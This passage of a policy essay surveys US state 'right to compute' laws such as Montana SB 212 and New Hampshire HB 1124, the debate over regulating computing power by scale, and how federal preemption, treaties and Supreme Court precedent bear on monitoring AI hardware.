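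The House passed HB 1124 by voice vote in March 2026. According to the New Hampshire General Court's docket, the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, after a 5–0 committee vote. Since 2026 was the second year of the legislative term, this effectively ended the bill, and its sponsors would have to introduce a new one. The bill had drawn 96 public submissions against it, 11 in favour and 1 neutral, according to NH Cornerstone's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). People choose whether to make a submission, so these figures are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

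| State | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | In force since April 2025 |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment CACR 6 | Rejected by the House in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House, then ended in Senate study |
| Ohio | HB 392 | Not known to have passed; lapses with the legislature at the end of the year |
| South Carolina | H 4657 | Not known to have passed before the 2025–26 session ended |

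Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* also named South Dakota as considering such a law. In April 2026, ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* described New Hampshire as potentially the second state, after Montana, to enact one. No other state is known to have enacted one since.

### The argument over scale

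Supporters of these laws want governments to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing power. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, give the example of a family that needs special approval to run its home server because the state considers it too powerful. Both work for the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology. They concede that the thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have affected only the largest developers, but they think the bill would have set a precedent for regulating computing power at any threshold.

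That worry has some basis, because MIRI's limit on unmonitored hardware might have to fall as training becomes more efficient. A legal right would require the government to justify each reduction.

But the supporters' principle would also rule out the high thresholds that keep home computers exempt. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Chinault told New Hampshire's legislators that the bill would prevent bans based "solely on scale, energy use, or computational intensity". Frontier training runs differ from hobbyists' mainly in scale. A state that couldn't consider scale would have to regulate according to what people train and why, which would require inspecting their code and data much more closely.

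Chinault also argued that limits on computing tend to hurt students and small firms first, because those groups are the least able to deal with permits. This is true of low limits, such as the one that would make a university lab register seventeen old A100s, but not of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Critics point out that large companies benefit from these laws too. Gizmodo remarked that the bills had conveniently appeared while some of the world's biggest corporations were racing to build datacenters. NetChoice, a trade association of large technology companies, supported HB 1124. In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), it welcomes the bill's strict scrutiny standard for anything "from basic software to advanced AI". Montana's act refers to "citizens'" rights, which might exclude companies, but it also protects any "owner". A court would probably let a company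 rely on it.

Gizmodo also objects that the laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI. Because the definition of computational resources includes platforms, services and algorithms, a company could invoke the right against a privacy rule for a phone app or a safety rule for a chatbot. Chinault assured legislators that HB 1124 would leave consumer protection, safety, privacy and criminal laws in force, but the bill expressly preserves only intellectual property law and federal law. It otherwise leaves it to courts to find a compelling interest or an unlawful purpose.

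The Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because innovators could challenge overly burdensome rules. Such challenges would be much easier for companies with legal departments than for individuals. Chinault himself suggested adding a section on how citizens and businesses could dispute a violation.

A narrower law could avoid most of these problems. It could require the state to meet the strict test before restricting or monitoring hardware that individuals own for private use, up to a stated capacity. Ordinary regulation would still apply to large datacenters. Such a law would do less for the technology industry, so it might attract fewer powerful supporters.

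### Federal law comes first

State laws can't protect computers from valid federal law, which overrides conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Montana's act defines a "government entity" as a unit of state or local government and states that nothing in it preempts federal law. If Congress required H100 owners to register, those in Montana would have to comply.

The same is true of a treaty like MIRI's. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that carried out a treaty on migratory birds, despite Missouri's claim that the birds were for the state to regulate. A treaty on AI would probably need legislation from Congress before it affected private owners. Owners could then still rely on the federal Constitution, but not on a right to compute under state law.

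A state could refuse to help, however. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress couldn't order local police to run background checks on people buying handguns. By the same reasoning, Montana could decline to let its police inspect graphics cards for a federal agency. Federal agents would then have to do the inspections themselves, which would greatly hinder enforcement of a rule that covered millions of homes but would hardly affect one that covered a few dozen datacenters.

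Congress has several times considered preempting state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that failed in 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. Congress then declined to include a similar measure in that year's defense bill.

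President Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to issue guidance, attach conditions to federal funding and challenge state laws in court, but doesn't itself invalidate any state law. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to bring these challenges, though it had filed no lawsuits by the time Baker Botts wrote. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah.

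The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws has had mixed results. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed its law against algorithmic discrimination when the administration singled it out in a July proposal. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

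Two proposals from 2026 would have Congress override state AI laws, which the executive order can't do. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would preempt some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), specifically those "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, but they had not published a text (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

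Preemption of this kind could help private owners at first. A state rule on training runs would probably count as a law targeting AI development, so preemption would remove the threat that right-to-compute laws were written to meet. Montana's act would probably survive, since it restrains the state and not developers. But the federal government would then hold the power to monitor training, and the act doesn't protect owners against federal monitoring. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because it would preempt so many state laws.

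No general federal law preempted state AI laws in early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard. The administration prefers light regulation and could veto any bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

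Owners who want protection from federal monitoring would therefore need it from Congress, which could use gun law as a model. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bars federal agencies from using new regulations to create a general register of guns or their owners, but it left an older federal register of machine guns in place. Congress could similarly forbid a register of personal computers and graphics cards while allowing one for large AI clusters. An agency couldn't remove that protection on its own, though a later Congress could repeal it.
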